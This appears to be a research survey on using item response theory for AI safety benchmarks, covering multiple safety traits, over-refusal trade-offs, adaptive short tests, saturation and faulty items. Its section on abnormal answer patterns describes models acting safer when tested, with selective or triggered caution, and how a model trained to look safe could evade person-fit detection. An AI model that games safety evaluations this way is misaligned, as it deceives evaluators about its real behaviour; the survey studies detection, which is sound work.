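The loss of discrimination reduces an item's information even more, because information depends on the square of discrimination. If each selected AdvBench item kept 28% of its discrimination, it would have only about 8% of the peak information estimated from the first fit. If it kept 68%, it would have about 46%. Even with priors, a short test is probably less precise than its estimated item parameters imply.

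Retention can rise without the estimates becoming more accurate. A prior that forced every item to the same discrimination would give 100% retention but make the parameter useless. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report that their priors left most of the estimates unchanged, which makes this explanation for the higher retention less likely. Tests on models left out of the fit, described below, give more direct evidence about accuracy.

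### Three traits

Each of the 134 models had eight estimated abilities, one for each benchmark. If all the benchmarks measured a single trait called safety, a model that was high on one would tend to be high on the others. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used factor analysis to look for a small number of underlying traits that could produce the correlations among the abilities. One trait explained 47% of the variance in the abilities, two explained 69% and three explained 77%.

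The first trait, named refusal strictness, has HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB at one end and OR-Bench-Hard at the other. Models' abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlated at 0.89, so the two benchmarks rank models in nearly the same way. Their correlations with OR-Bench-Hard were between −0.67 and −0.77, meaning models that refused more harmful requests tended to answer fewer harmless ones.

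The second trait, truthfulness, covers TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer and is almost unrelated to refusal strictness. The third, contextual harm, covers AdvBench and Health-ORSC and has a correlation of 0.65 with refusal strictness.

The evidence is strong for more than one trait but weaker for exactly three. One common measure of fit reached the usual standard only with three traits, and another never reached it. When the researchers also fitted traits directly to the answers on individual items, a second trait improved predictions for new models much more than a third did, and two traits scored best on one criterion. They regard "at least two" as the firm conclusion. In the forum post, they describe the 77% as variation "across all the items", but the paper's figure is for the eight benchmark abilities, which are much less noisy than single answers.

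The names of the second and third traits also deserve some caution, because each trait rests on only two benchmarks. Do-Not-Answer tests whether models refuse harmful requests, so it fits oddly under truthfulness. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two benchmarks scored by text matching, and they may group together partly because text matching makes similar mistakes on both. Rescoring both with a language model as judge would help settle this. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe the names as summaries that still need validation.

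Other studies have found that even a single benchmark can mix traits. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) analysed 81 language models on 398 HarmBench items, which include direct requests, requests with a longer context and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. A statistical model with a separate trait for each type of request predicted held-out answers better than any single-trait model in all five random splits of the data. The traits for direct and contextual requests had a correlation of 0.79, but the copyright trait had correlations of only 0.45 and 0.60 with them. This is probably because reproducing a song lyric depends on whether the language model memorized it, as well as on its willingness to refuse.

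*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit research institute Ai2, found similar results. It fitted an IRT model with several traits to 100 language models on 16 benchmarks, without specifying what each benchmark was meant to measure. Two main traits emerged, safety and general reasoning. HarmBench's copyright items were much less related to safety than its other items. Scores on BBQ, a test of social bias that evaluators often count as a safety benchmark, correlated at 0.85 with general reasoning and almost not at all with safety.

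### Whether safer models refuse too much

The negative correlation between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones could mean that current training methods make models stricter about everything. *SSP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for safety, security and privacy, further supports this explanation, with a correlation of 0.84 between safety scores and the rate of refusing harmless requests.

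But Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open-weight models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it gave unsafe responses to harmful ones. A trade-off should produce a clearly negative correlation.

Saturation may explain part of the disagreement. Several of the 21 models almost never gave an unsafe response, so there was little variation in which to detect a correlation. Harder harmful prompts might have separated these models. The sample also included some models that did poorly on both harmless and harmful prompts. For example, Airavata, a small model for Hindi, refused 41% of harmless prompts on OR-Bench and still gave unsafe responses to 12% of harmful ones.

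The same data show that a trade-off isn't inevitable. Qwen2.5-7B refused 0.8% of harmless prompts and gave unsafe responses to 0.16% of harmful ones. Llama 3 8B had a similarly low rate of unsafe responses, 0.3%, but refused 11% of harmless prompts. The correlation that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found therefore describes the models in their sample, and it could weaken if developers get better at teaching models to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

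### Difficult on which trait

An item's difficulty is a position on a trait, so the number means little until the evaluator names the trait and says which direction counts as high. For example, a model of average willingness to answer has a 50% chance of passing an OR-Bench-Hard prompt with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1. A model that is one standard deviation stricter than average on HarmBench, and so ranks as safer there, has only about a 33% chance, because the correlation of −0.7 between the two benchmarks puts its expected position on the OR-Bench-Hard scale at −0.7.

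If an evaluator fitted one "safety" trait to both benchmarks, many OR-Bench-Hard items would have negative discrimination, meaning that the chance of passing falls as the supposed ability rises. An automatic filter might then discard these items as faulty, even though they measure willingness to answer well.

Mixing traits in one score can also make an item's difficulty depend on who built the model. Stewart and colleagues compared OpenAI and Anthropic models with similar overall ability on HarmBench and found 13 items on which one company's models did significantly better than the other's. When they matched the models separately on direct, contextual and copyright requests, only one such item remained. An item can therefore look unusually hard for one group of models because the evaluator matched them on too broad a score. There may still be real differences between the companies, since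 the separate ability estimates could have hidden them.

### Traits where more is not always better

In the 2PL, a higher ability always gives a better chance of passing. This assumption is reasonable for arithmetic, but less so for caution. A nurse who asks for the maximum safe dose of a drug needs an answer with suitable warnings. A reckless model might give a dangerous answer and a very strict one might refuse, and neither would help the nurse.

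Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, proposed an IRT model for such cases. They call these traits propensities, meaning what a model tends to do as opposed to what it can do. In place of one difficulty, each item has a lower bound, b_l, and an upper bound, b_u. A model is likely to pass if its propensity lies between them:

P = A × σ(a′(θ − b_l)) × σ(a′(b_u − θ))

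The first logistic function rises as θ passes the lower bound, and the second falls as θ passes the upper one, so their product is a curve with a single peak between the bounds. The slope a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1, where r is half the distance between the bounds, makes the sides steeper when the band is narrow. The factor A = 1/σ(a′r)² raises the peak to exactly 1.

Suppose the nurse's question has bounds of −1 and 1 on a scale of caution, with a = 1. A model at 0 always passes. A model at either bound passes 57% of the time, and a model at −2 or 2 passes 7% of the time.

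The width of the band shows how biased a model can be and still pass the item. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give the example of a model that must choose the pot with more money. If a red pot holds $100 and a blue pot holds $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice, but if the blue pot holds $200, only a strong one does. A single difficulty number is not enough, because an item that only a perfectly balanced model passes and an item on which the propensity makes no difference would both have a midpoint of 0.

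Without an upper bound, the second logistic function equals 1 and the formula reduces to a 2PL with difficulty b_l. On a scale of refusal strictness, a clearly harmful HarmBench prompt would have no upper bound, because no amount of strictness causes a fail, and a harmless OR-Bench-Hard prompt would have no lower bound. Both benchmarks could then share one scale, along with items like the nurse's question that need both bounds. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested four propensities other than refusal: a preference for red or blue, risk aversion, introversion, and the tendency to answer questions beyond one's knowledge.

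They also obtained the bounds differently, by having GPT-4.1 read each item and judge, on a written scale from −3 to +3, which levels of the propensity would lead to the right choice. The bounds therefore depend on how well GPT-4.1 applies the scale rather than on a calibration cohort.

To test the method, the researchers instructed 12 models to show each propensity at seven strengths and estimated the propensity from their answers. The estimates correlated with the instructed strengths at 0.9 or higher in 37 of 48 combinations of model and propensity. Introversion was the exception, with only four models reaching that level. Adding propensities to a set of capability ratings slightly improved predictions of which questions a model would get right, raising AUROC by 0.019 on benchmarks that the predictor had not seen.

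A follow-up, *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026), extended the approach to 28 propensities, including need for power, conformity and Machiavellianism. One language model wrote items to match a target band, and another estimated the band without seeing the target. The two agreed exactly on 31% of items, and on 83% both bounds were within one level. The 83% is a weak result because every target band cut off one end of the scale at one of three adjacent levels. A rater who recognized only which end was cut off, and always chose the middle level, would agree exactly on a third of the items and come within one level on all of them. The follow-up doesn't include propensity estimates for any AI system, so the quality of these items is largely unknown.

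### How short a test can be

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also asked how many items an evaluator needs. They fitted the 2PL to 75% of the models, used the fit to choose items, and then tried to reproduce the full scores of the remaining 25%. They repeated this with 20 random splits and compared the chosen items with random sets of the same size.

They built a fixed 25-item test for each of the three traits. These 75 items are 1.5% of the total.

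| Trait | Error, chosen items | Error, random items | Rank correlation, chosen items | Rank correlation, random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 0.065 | 0.067 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

The chosen items did better than random ones on every trait, though the gain for contextual harm was tiny. Random items were already quite good for refusal strictness, so most of the saving there comes from redundancy in the benchmarks rather than from IRT.

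An error of 0.047 probably means about five percentage points, because the paper measures error on the full benchmark score, which runs from 0 to 1. An error of that size is small enough to tell a strict model from a permissive one but too large to rank two models with nearly equal scores. In the forum post, the researchers describe the errors as about 5% of a standard deviation. That is hard to reconcile with the rank correlations, which would be very close to 1 if the errors were so small.

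Adaptive testing needed even fewer items. On HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, testing with ten adaptively chosen items gave 18–34% less error than testing with ten random ones, and ranked the models with a correlation of 0.92–0.94. Using only ten items reduces the number of items by 97–99%.

The advantage of adaptive testing shrank as the tests got longer. At 25 items, its error was only 4–21% lower than with random items. At 50 items, random sets did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks, probably because the target is the average over all items, including the easy and poorly discriminating ones that an adaptive test avoids but a large enough random sample represents. For a combined score from all eight benchmarks, adaptive testing had the lower error at every length tested. It took about 55 random items to match the error of 25 adaptive ones, and the two methods became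 nearly equal only beyond 100 items.

How the researchers combined the benchmarks mattered even more than which items they chose. A plain average of the eight scores rises both when a model refuses harmful requests and when it answers harmless ones, so some of the differences between models cancel out. With 25 random items, the ranking on this average correlated at 0.65 with the full ranking. When the researchers reversed OR-Bench-Hard, so that refusing harmless requests raised the score, the correlation rose to 0.82. The reversed score is easier to estimate from a few items, but it measures strictness, and a developer who tried to maximize it would make the model less useful.

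### Finding abnormal patterns of answers

A model that detects it is being tested could behave more safely than usual, which would inflate its score. The score alone wouldn't reveal this, but IRT offers a partial check. It predicts which items a model of a given ability should pass, and person-fit statistics measure how far the model's actual answers depart from that prediction.

Suppose two models each refuse two of four harmful prompts. If the prompts have equal discrimination, both models have the same estimated ability and the same predicted chance of refusing each prompt.

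| Prompt | Predicted chance of refusal | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | Refuses | Refuses |
| 2 | 80% | Refuses | Complies |
| 3 | 20% | Complies | Refuses |
| 4 | 10% | Complies | Complies |

The probability of model A's pattern is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 52%. The probability of model B's is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.9, or about 3%. Model B complied with a prompt that models like it usually refuse, and refused one that they usually comply with.

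To calculate their statistic, l_z, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues took the logarithm of this probability, subtracted the value expected for a model of that ability and divided by the standard deviation. Here l_z is 0.8 for model A and −1.5 for model B. They flagged any model at or below −0.87, and chose this cutoff to give a false-positive rate of 10% among 171 ordinary models.

To test the method, the researchers used system prompts to make models more cautious on 196 direct requests from HarmBench. They call this sandbagging, a term that usually means doing badly on purpose, but here it raised the models' safety scores and hid their ordinary behaviour. Some models became more cautious on every item, and others only in the category of harm where they were weakest or only when a trigger was present.

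Person-fit flagged 90% of the runs in which the model was cautious only in its weakest category and 97% of those with a trigger, but only 35% of those in which it was cautious throughout. A selectively cautious model is easier to flag because, like model B, it refuses some difficult prompts but still complies with easier ones. A model that becomes more cautious on everything looks much like an ordinary model with higher ability. These rates are rough because each comes from only 30 or 31 runs.

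Detecting uniform caution requires an earlier measurement of the same model. The researchers estimated each model's ability again with 40 items and compared the new estimate with the previous one. Uniform caution raised the estimate by a median of 1.69 units, and the comparison caught 84% of such runs. Combining it with the person-fit check caught 94–97% of runs of every kind. The researchers don't give a false-positive rate for the combination, but it can't be lower than the 10% for person-fit alone.

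At that rate, if 5 of 100 models were selectively cautious, person-fit would flag four or five of them and nine or ten ordinary models, so about two-thirds of the flags would be false alarms. A flag is therefore a reason to examine a model more closely, for instance by reading its answers to the items it unexpectedly passed or failed.

A model can also fit poorly without any change in behaviour if a benchmark mixes traits, because a model that is strong on one trait and weak on another will have an unusual pattern of responses. Using only HarmBench's direct requests probably reduced this problem.

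Fonseca Rivera and colleagues suggest that companies using models over the internet also compare a model's answers, item by item, with its earlier answers. This can reveal that a provider has replaced the model with a different one of similar ability. In their sample, 41 pairs of models were too close in ability for a 40-item test to separate on any benchmark, yet half of these pairs disagreed on at least 1,052 items. Two models with the same θ can evidently fail quite different items. Even two runs of the same model would disagree on some items, especially on TruthfulQA, so the researchers compared the disagreement between models with the disagreement between repeated runs. The method correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models.

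The person-fit results are limited mainly because the models were following instructions and had no training in how to avoid detection. A model trained to look safe might spread its extra refusals more plausibly, refusing the easier prompts first and the harder ones only occasionally. Its answers would then fit the 2PL well at a higher ability, and person-fit statistics would reveal little. The researchers published the item difficulties to help auditors, but this would also make such training easier.

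## Saturated scores and adaptive testing on six safety benchmarks

An adaptive test gives each model the items that best measure ability at that model's level. It can reduce the number of items an evaluation needs, and it might also separate models whose ordinary scores are all near the maximum. Hofmann and colleagues developed an adaptive method called Fluid Benchmarking for capability tests. Spagliardi and colleagues applied it to safety benchmarks and found that some needed far fewer items while others needed just as many as before. Their evidence that IRT can separate models with saturated scores is weaker than it first appears.

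### The adaptive loop

Fluid Benchmarking needs a 2PL that researchers have already fitted to the answers of other models. Testing a new model then takes four steps:

1. Set the model's estimated ability to 0.
2. Calculate the Fisher information of every unused item at the current estimate, and give the model the item with the highest value.
3. Grade the answer and estimate ability again from all the answers so far. A bell-curve prior keeps the estimate near 0 while there are few answers.
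4. Return to step 2, and stop after a fixed number of items or once the standard error is small enough.

Suppose the first item has a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 2, and the model passes it. The ability estimate rises from 0 to 0.52. Among unused items with a discrimination of 2, one with a difficulty of 0.5 has an information of 1.0 at that ability, while one with a difficulty of −1 has only 0.17, so the procedure picks the item at 0.5. If the model fails it, the estimate falls to 0.16. The standard error, which the prior sets at 1 before the test, is 0.75 after one answer and 0.59 after two.

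Hofmann and colleagues fitted a separate 2PL to each of six capability benchmarks, using 102 language models from a public leaderboard. They then tested six other models, using 61 to 94 checkpoints from each model's training run. The table compares three ways of scoring a checkpoint with 100 items.

| Measure | Random items, plain accuracy | Random items, IRT ability | Fluid Benchmarking |
|---|---|---|---|
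| Error in predicting rank on a related benchmark | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| Fluctuation from one checkpoint to the next | 19.8 | 17.8 | 6.1 |
| Correlation of the score with training progress | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.85 |

Rank prediction improved mostly because an IRT ability estimate replaced accuracy, while adaptive item selection was the main reason scores became steadier. Fluid Benchmarking with 50 items also outperformed full-benchmark accuracy on all three measures.

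The method also largely avoided mislabelled questions. Random sets of 100 questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, contained 0.75 mislabelled questions on average, compared with 0.01 for adaptive sets. Mislabelled questions tend to have low discrimination, so the method rarely selects them.

A fixed test length was wasteful. The researchers instead stopped each test once its standard error fell below the typical gap between neighbouring models on the leaderboard. Under this rule, one model needed about 20 HellaSwag items early in training and more than 80 midway through.

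The test for saturation was whether scores kept rising as training continued. OLMo2-7B's accuracy on HellaSwag was flat over the last 30% of its training, but its estimated ability kept rising. This is good evidence that the ability estimate measured real progress, because more training normally makes a model more capable. Safety evaluators have no equivalent check, because more training doesn't necessarily make a model safer.

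### Six benchmarks and a held-out test

Spagliardi and colleagues took results for four benchmarks from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard, and ran 29 models on the other two for about $100.

| Benchmark | Content | Models | Items | Models scoring above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | Harmful requests in 314 risk categories | 82 | 5,694 | 0 |
| Anthropic Red Team | Adversarial conversations written by people | 77 | 1,000 | 67 |
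| HarmBench | Direct harmful requests | 77 | 400 | 19 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | Short screening test in five areas of harm | 77 | 100 | Some, number not given |
| SafetyBench | Multiple-choice safety questions | 29 | 11,435 | 0 |
| WMDP (biology) | Multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge | 29 | 1,273 | 0 |

To test the short versions, they randomly set aside ten models and fitted the 2PL to the rest. That left 67 to 72 models for calibration on the HELM benchmarks, but only 19 on SafetyBench and WMDP. They ranked the ten held-out models with a few items and compared the result with the ranking by raw score on the full benchmark. They repeated this with 70 to 100 random splits and averaged the Spearman correlations.

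The success threshold, a correlation of 0.90, allows many small ranking errors. If a short test swapped the first model with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on through all ten, the correlation would still be 0.94.

Because the target is the raw ranking, the test also can't show that IRT is better than raw scores. If the ability estimates ranked the models more accurately than the full benchmark did, every improvement would count as an error. Hofmann and colleagues avoided this by predicting ranks on a second benchmark of the same skill. Spagliardi and colleagues consider this check poorly suited to safety because safety benchmarks target different harms, but it should be possible for some pairs of benchmarks. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench ranked models nearly the same way in the 192-model study, so an evaluator could check whether a short HarmBench test predicts SORRY-Bench ranks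 better than raw HarmBench scores do.

### Whether ability separates saturated scores

On Anthropic Red Team, the 67 models that scored above 0.95 had fitted abilities from 1.19 to 6.06. Spagliardi and colleagues conclude that models with similarly safe raw scores, such as 0.957 and 0.999, can differ by nearly five units of ability.

Those two scores look similar only because they are written as proportions. On 1,000 items, they correspond to 43 failures and 1 failure. Their log odds differ by 3.8 even without an IRT model, so most of the apparent stretch could come from the logistic scale.

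The table gives 95% intervals for these two models and for a third with no failures. The failure-rate column uses only the raw counts. The ability column uses the same formula as Spagliardi and colleagues, but applies it to an invented benchmark of 1,000 identical items, each with difficulty 0 and discrimination 1.

| Failures in 1,000 items | Failure rate, 95% interval | Ability | Ability, 95% interval |
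|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | 3.1% to 5.7% | 3.0 | 2.7 to 3.3 |
| 1 | 0.003% to 0.56% | 5.1 | 4.4 to 5.8 |
| 0 | 0% to 0.37% | 5.2 | 4.5 to 6.0 |

The intervals for 43 failures and 1 failure are far apart in both columns, so raw counts are enough to separate those models. The intervals for 1 failure and 0 failures overlap almost completely in both columns, and the fitted abilities differ by 0.15, with a standard error of about 0.4 each.

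No statistical model can make this last distinction reliable. When only one of two equally safe models fails a prompt, it is equally likely to be either one. A single failure therefore gives one model a better score regardless of which is safer. If one model has no failures, the other must fail at least six prompts before a split that uneven would have less than a 5% chance of occurring between equally safe models.

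Real items differ in discrimination, so IRT can give different ability estimates to two models that each failed one item. Under the 2PL, when both models have taken the whole benchmark, the one that failed the more discriminating item gets the lower estimate. But few models fail these items, so the items' discriminations are uncertain. In cohorts of this size, the filter that Spagliardi and colleagues used to remove uninformative items keeps even an item that only one model failed.

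The gap of "nearly five units" is also hard to interpret because the scale's zero point and unit come from priors on the abilities and difficulties. A unit is not a standard deviation of this cohort, and the cohort's average is well above zero, since 67 of the 77 models are at 1.19 or higher.

A better test would be to split the 1,000 items in half, estimate the abilities of the 67 models from one half, and see whether those estimates predict failures on the other half better than raw scores do. Spagliardi and colleagues don't report such a test for the saturated models. They acknowledge that they checked how well the 2PL reproduces each item's pass rate on the same answers they used to fit it.

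Perfect scores are even weaker evidence on smaller benchmarks. A model with no failures on HarmBench's 400 items could have a failure rate of up to 0.9%, and a model with no failures on SimpleSafetyTests' 100 items could have a failure rate of up to 3.6%.

### How many items the short tests needed

The table shows the smallest test size at which Fluid Benchmarking reached a correlation of 0.90, and the best result from random items at that size.

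| Benchmark | Items needed | Share of benchmark | Correlation, adaptive | Correlation, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 6 | 0.1% | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 51 | 5% | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| HarmBench | 17 | 4% | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 20 | 20% | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 78 | 6% | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | Not reached with 3,000 | Over 26% | 0.82 | 0.97 |

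Adaptive selection needed only six of AIR-Bench's 5,694 items, but most of that saving comes from redundancy in the benchmark. With 38 random items, the correlation was already 0.93, so adaptive selection saves only a few dozen prompts per model compared with random sampling. It was more useful on Anthropic Red Team, where it outperformed random selection up to about 260 items, although the gap was small by then.

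On HarmBench, random selection did as well as IRT, probably because the models differ so much that almost any prompts will rank them. Seventeen random prompts ranked ten models with a correlation of 0.92, which would be unlikely unless the models' scores were quite far apart. Spagliardi and colleagues suggest instead that the models differ too little for item selection to matter, which is hard to reconcile with this result. In the 192-model study, adaptive selection did help with ten HarmBench items, though that study measured error in the score rather than ranking.

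Adaptive testing failed most clearly on SafetyBench. With 19 items it reached about 0.71, against 0.46 for random selection, but random selection reached 0.90 with about 556 items, while the adaptive test was still at 0.82 with 3,000. This is probably because the most informative items cover the benchmark unevenly. A variant that took items in turn from four bands of difficulty reached 0.84 with 68 items, when both the adaptive and random tests were at about 0.70. Because the calibration used only 19 models, some of the selected items may also have looked discriminating by chance.

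That variant is one of several fixed short tests, which give every model the same items. A version without the difficulty bands repeatedly adds the item that most reduces the sum of the standard errors of the calibration models' ability estimates. This version reached 0.90 on AIR-Bench with 0.2% of the items, and it saved 80% to 92% of the items on the other benchmarks where it was useful. Fixed tests usually need somewhat more items than adaptive ones, but an evaluator can run them without special software and compare models on identical prompts.

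Either kind of test is worthwhile only if many models will take it. Calibrating AIR-Bench used about 467,000 responses, equal to 82 full evaluations. Those responses were already available from HELM Safety, but an evaluator with a new benchmark would have to collect responses before calibrating it.

### Predicting the savings from discrimination

Adaptive testing saves more when a few items are far more informative than the rest. Spagliardi and colleagues therefore propose the coefficient of variation of discrimination as a rough predictor of savings. It is the standard deviation of the items' discriminations divided by their mean, so it is 0 if all items discriminate equally well. Because information depends on the square of discrimination, even a moderate spread concentrates much of the information in a few items.

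The coefficient was 0.97 for WMDP, 0.93 for SafetyBench, 0.92 for AIR-Bench, 0.69 for Anthropic Red Team, 0.61 for HarmBench and 0.46 for SimpleSafetyTests. These values don't predict the gains in the table well. SimpleSafetyTests has the lowest coefficient and one of the largest gains over random items, while WMDP has the highest coefficient and a small gain. This comparison is rough because test sizes differ between benchmarks, but Spagliardi and colleagues also say the coefficient misses other factors, such as how much the models agree.

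The coefficient doesn't take difficulty into account either, so a wide spread of discrimination won't help if the most discriminating items all suit weaker models. An evaluator who already has a full table of answers can hold out some models and compare adaptive with random item selection on them.

### Reweighting, harder items and linked scales

Fitting IRT to a saturated benchmark gives more weight to the items that still separate models. This takes little compute because it uses existing answers, but it can't reveal differences that those answers don't show. Items that every model passes add no information to the fit, and models that pass every item stay tied.

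Adding harder items produces new evidence. If discriminations are equal, one new prompt that a model passes half the time gives about as much information as 250 old ones that it passes 99.9% of the time. Writing such prompts is difficult, and researchers have tried to generate items at a chosen difficulty.

Scores on a harder test also can't be compared directly with past results. A model that scores 70% on the new test may be safer than one that scored 95% on the old test. Linking makes the scores comparable by putting both tests on one scale, using items that appear in both tests or models evaluated on both.

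With shared items, an evaluator keeps some old prompts in the new test and fits each test separately. If both fits use the same units and the shared items come out 1.2 units easier in the new one, adding 1.2 to every new ability and difficulty puts them on the old scale. The shared items must not have leaked into training data between the two tests, because newer models that had learned the expected responses would look safer than they are.

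Shared models can link tests in a similar way. Suppose two tests both have a slope of 1 and an old model scores 50% on the old test. A newer model scores 88% on the old test, which puts it 2 units above the old model, and 27% on the new test, which puts it 1 unit below that test's difficulty. The latest model scores 73% on the new test, which puts it 1 unit above that difficulty. Adding the three differences puts the latest model 4 units above the old one, even if the two have no test in common. An error in the newer model's scores would shift this estimate.

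The Epoch Capabilities Index links tests in this way. Epoch AI's *Overview* describes it as a single scale of general capability built from 41 benchmarks, linked through models tested on more than one of them. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which treats each benchmark as one item with its own difficulty and slope, and uses the logistic function to give the expected score instead of the chance of a pass. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the scale fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and every other model gets an estimate with a 90% credible interval relative to those two.

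A benchmark's slope affects how soon it saturates. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty on the index, 145.4, but a model needs about 35 more index points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI's steeper slope means it distinguishes well between models near its difficulty but stops being useful sooner. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years.

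The index also guards against saturated data by including a model only if at least four of its normalized benchmark scores are between 0.1 and 0.9. On Anthropic Red Team, at least 67 of the 77 models would have no score in that range, so the benchmark would be poorly suited to linking old and new safety tests.

A safety index would face a further problem, because linked tests need to measure the same trait. When Hofmann and colleagues fitted a single trait to all six of their benchmarks, the model Amber-6.7B's ability on the combined scale rose during training even though its TruthfulQA score fell. Linking HarmBench to a harder set of harmful requests seems reasonable, but a single scale for HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard would mix refusing harmful requests with answering harmless ones.

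### How quickly a calibration ages

Researchers estimate item difficulties from the models available at the time, and new models can make those estimates outdated within months. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize, is an extreme case. It gives a model simple games without explaining the rules or the goal, and scores how efficiently the model completes them compared with people playing for the first time.

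| Date in 2026 | Model | Score on the official or standard setup |
|---|---|---|
| March | Best at launch | 0.51% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% |

The March and July scores come from Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, and the September score comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reported the November scores.

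In March, the leading models failed nearly everything, so their responses would have provided almost no information for fitting a 2PL. Hofmann and colleagues point out that items which no calibration model passes all get the same maximum difficulty. When a stronger model arrives, an adaptive test quickly moves to these items but can't rank them by difficulty. They recommend refitting regularly. On ARC-AGI-3, a calibration from July would have been badly out of date by September. Safety benchmarks have the same problem at the other end of the scale. When every calibration model passes a set of items, the results don't indicate which ones a future model might fail.

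The setup around a model can change its score as much as a new model does. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 improved when it kept its earlier reasoning and compacted long histories. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level on the official setup, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with these settings. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra later reached 100% with a special setup. Each row in an IRT table should therefore represent a model with a particular setup.

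### Repeated attempts on items that look solved

A single attempt per item hides occasional failures. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 prompts that are easy for people, such as counting mugs in a picture. The prompts come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on one try, which would normally count as saturation. But they were consistently correct across variants and repeated tries on only 85.8% of families on average (range 80.5% to 92.4%).

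A model that averages 97% on a benchmark might always pass 97% of the items and always fail the other 3%, or it might have a 97% chance of passing each item on every attempt. The first model would pass 97% of the items four times in a row, while the second would pass only about 89%. Testing each item once can't distinguish the two models.

The exam probably exaggerates how unreliable models are on easy tasks in general. Kelly and colleagues kept a seed prompt only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts, which excluded prompts that all five passed on every attempt. This filter is sensible, however, for finding items that can still distinguish between strong models.

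Occasional failures matter more on a safety test because a user who wants a harmful answer can keep asking. If a model complies with a harmful prompt 1% of the time, a benchmark that tries the prompt once will record a refusal 99% of the time, but a user who tries it 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

Repeating a benchmark can also separate models that tie on a single run. Suppose two models take the 1,000 Anthropic Red Team items ten times each, and one fails 10 of the 10,000 attempts while the other fails 1. If the attempts are independent, two equally safe models would produce a split this uneven only about 1% of the time. The attempts must involve some randomness or rewording, since otherwise a model may repeat its answer. If all ten failures came from the same prompt, they would show a weakness on that prompt but reveal little about the model's safety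 on others.

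## Finding mislabelled and uninformative items in reward-model benchmarks

Some items don't separate models well, however often an evaluator repeats them. The models may all pass or all fail. The answer key may be wrong, the question may have several good answers, or the item may measure a different trait from the rest of the benchmark.

These faults matter a great deal in benchmarks for reward models, which score responses so that developers can train language models to produce the kind people prefer. Most items in these benchmarks are preference pairs, and a reward model passes an item by picking the response labelled as better. If the label is wrong, a reward model loses points for picking the better response, and a developer who relies on the score may choose a worse reward model for training.

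### What each fault looks like

Suppose ten models have evenly spaced abilities with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The table gives invented results from the weakest model to the strongest, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The last column shows each item's discrimination, estimated by a 2PL with the abilities held fixed.

| Item | Results, weakest to strongest | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
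| Sound | 0 0 0 1 0 1 0 1 1 1 | 1.9 |
| Everyone passes | 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 | No estimate |
| Everyone fails | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 | No estimate |
| Sound, but with the label reversed | 1 1 1 0 1 0 1 0 0 0 | −1.9 |
| Ambiguous | 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 1 1 0 | 0.07 |
| Measures another trait | 1 0 1 0 1 1 0 1 0 0 | −0.7 |

Every item except the two on which all models agree has a pass rate of 50% and a fitted difficulty of 0. These items differ only in which models pass them, so an evaluator who looked at pass rates alone would miss the faults. The ambiguous item's fitted difficulty means little, because difficulty estimates become unstable when discrimination is near zero.

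Reversing the label of a preference pair turns every pass into a fail and vice versa, so the item's discrimination keeps its size but changes sign. Many fitting programs allow only positive discriminations, so they would estimate the reversed item's discrimination as near zero, which makes it look like an ambiguous item.

The last row could be a perfectly sound OR-Bench-Hard prompt in a benchmark of harmful requests, since strict models tend to fail it.

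*FoundationalASSIST* (2026) lists guessing, unclear wording and irrelevant knowledge as common reasons for low discrimination in tests for people. It also reports that when language models were asked which of two questions better separates strong students from weak ones, every model did worse than chance. This suggests that having a language model read the questions is a poor substitute for analysing the answers.

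When a single trait drives the answers, sound items should correlate positively with each other, because models with more of that trait are more likely to pass each item. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, proved this for the Rasch model and used it to find faulty items. They ranked the items in nine benchmarks by their average correlation with the other items and had experts inspect the 50 lowest in each. In the benchmark where the method worked best, the experts confirmed faults in 84% of the inspected items.

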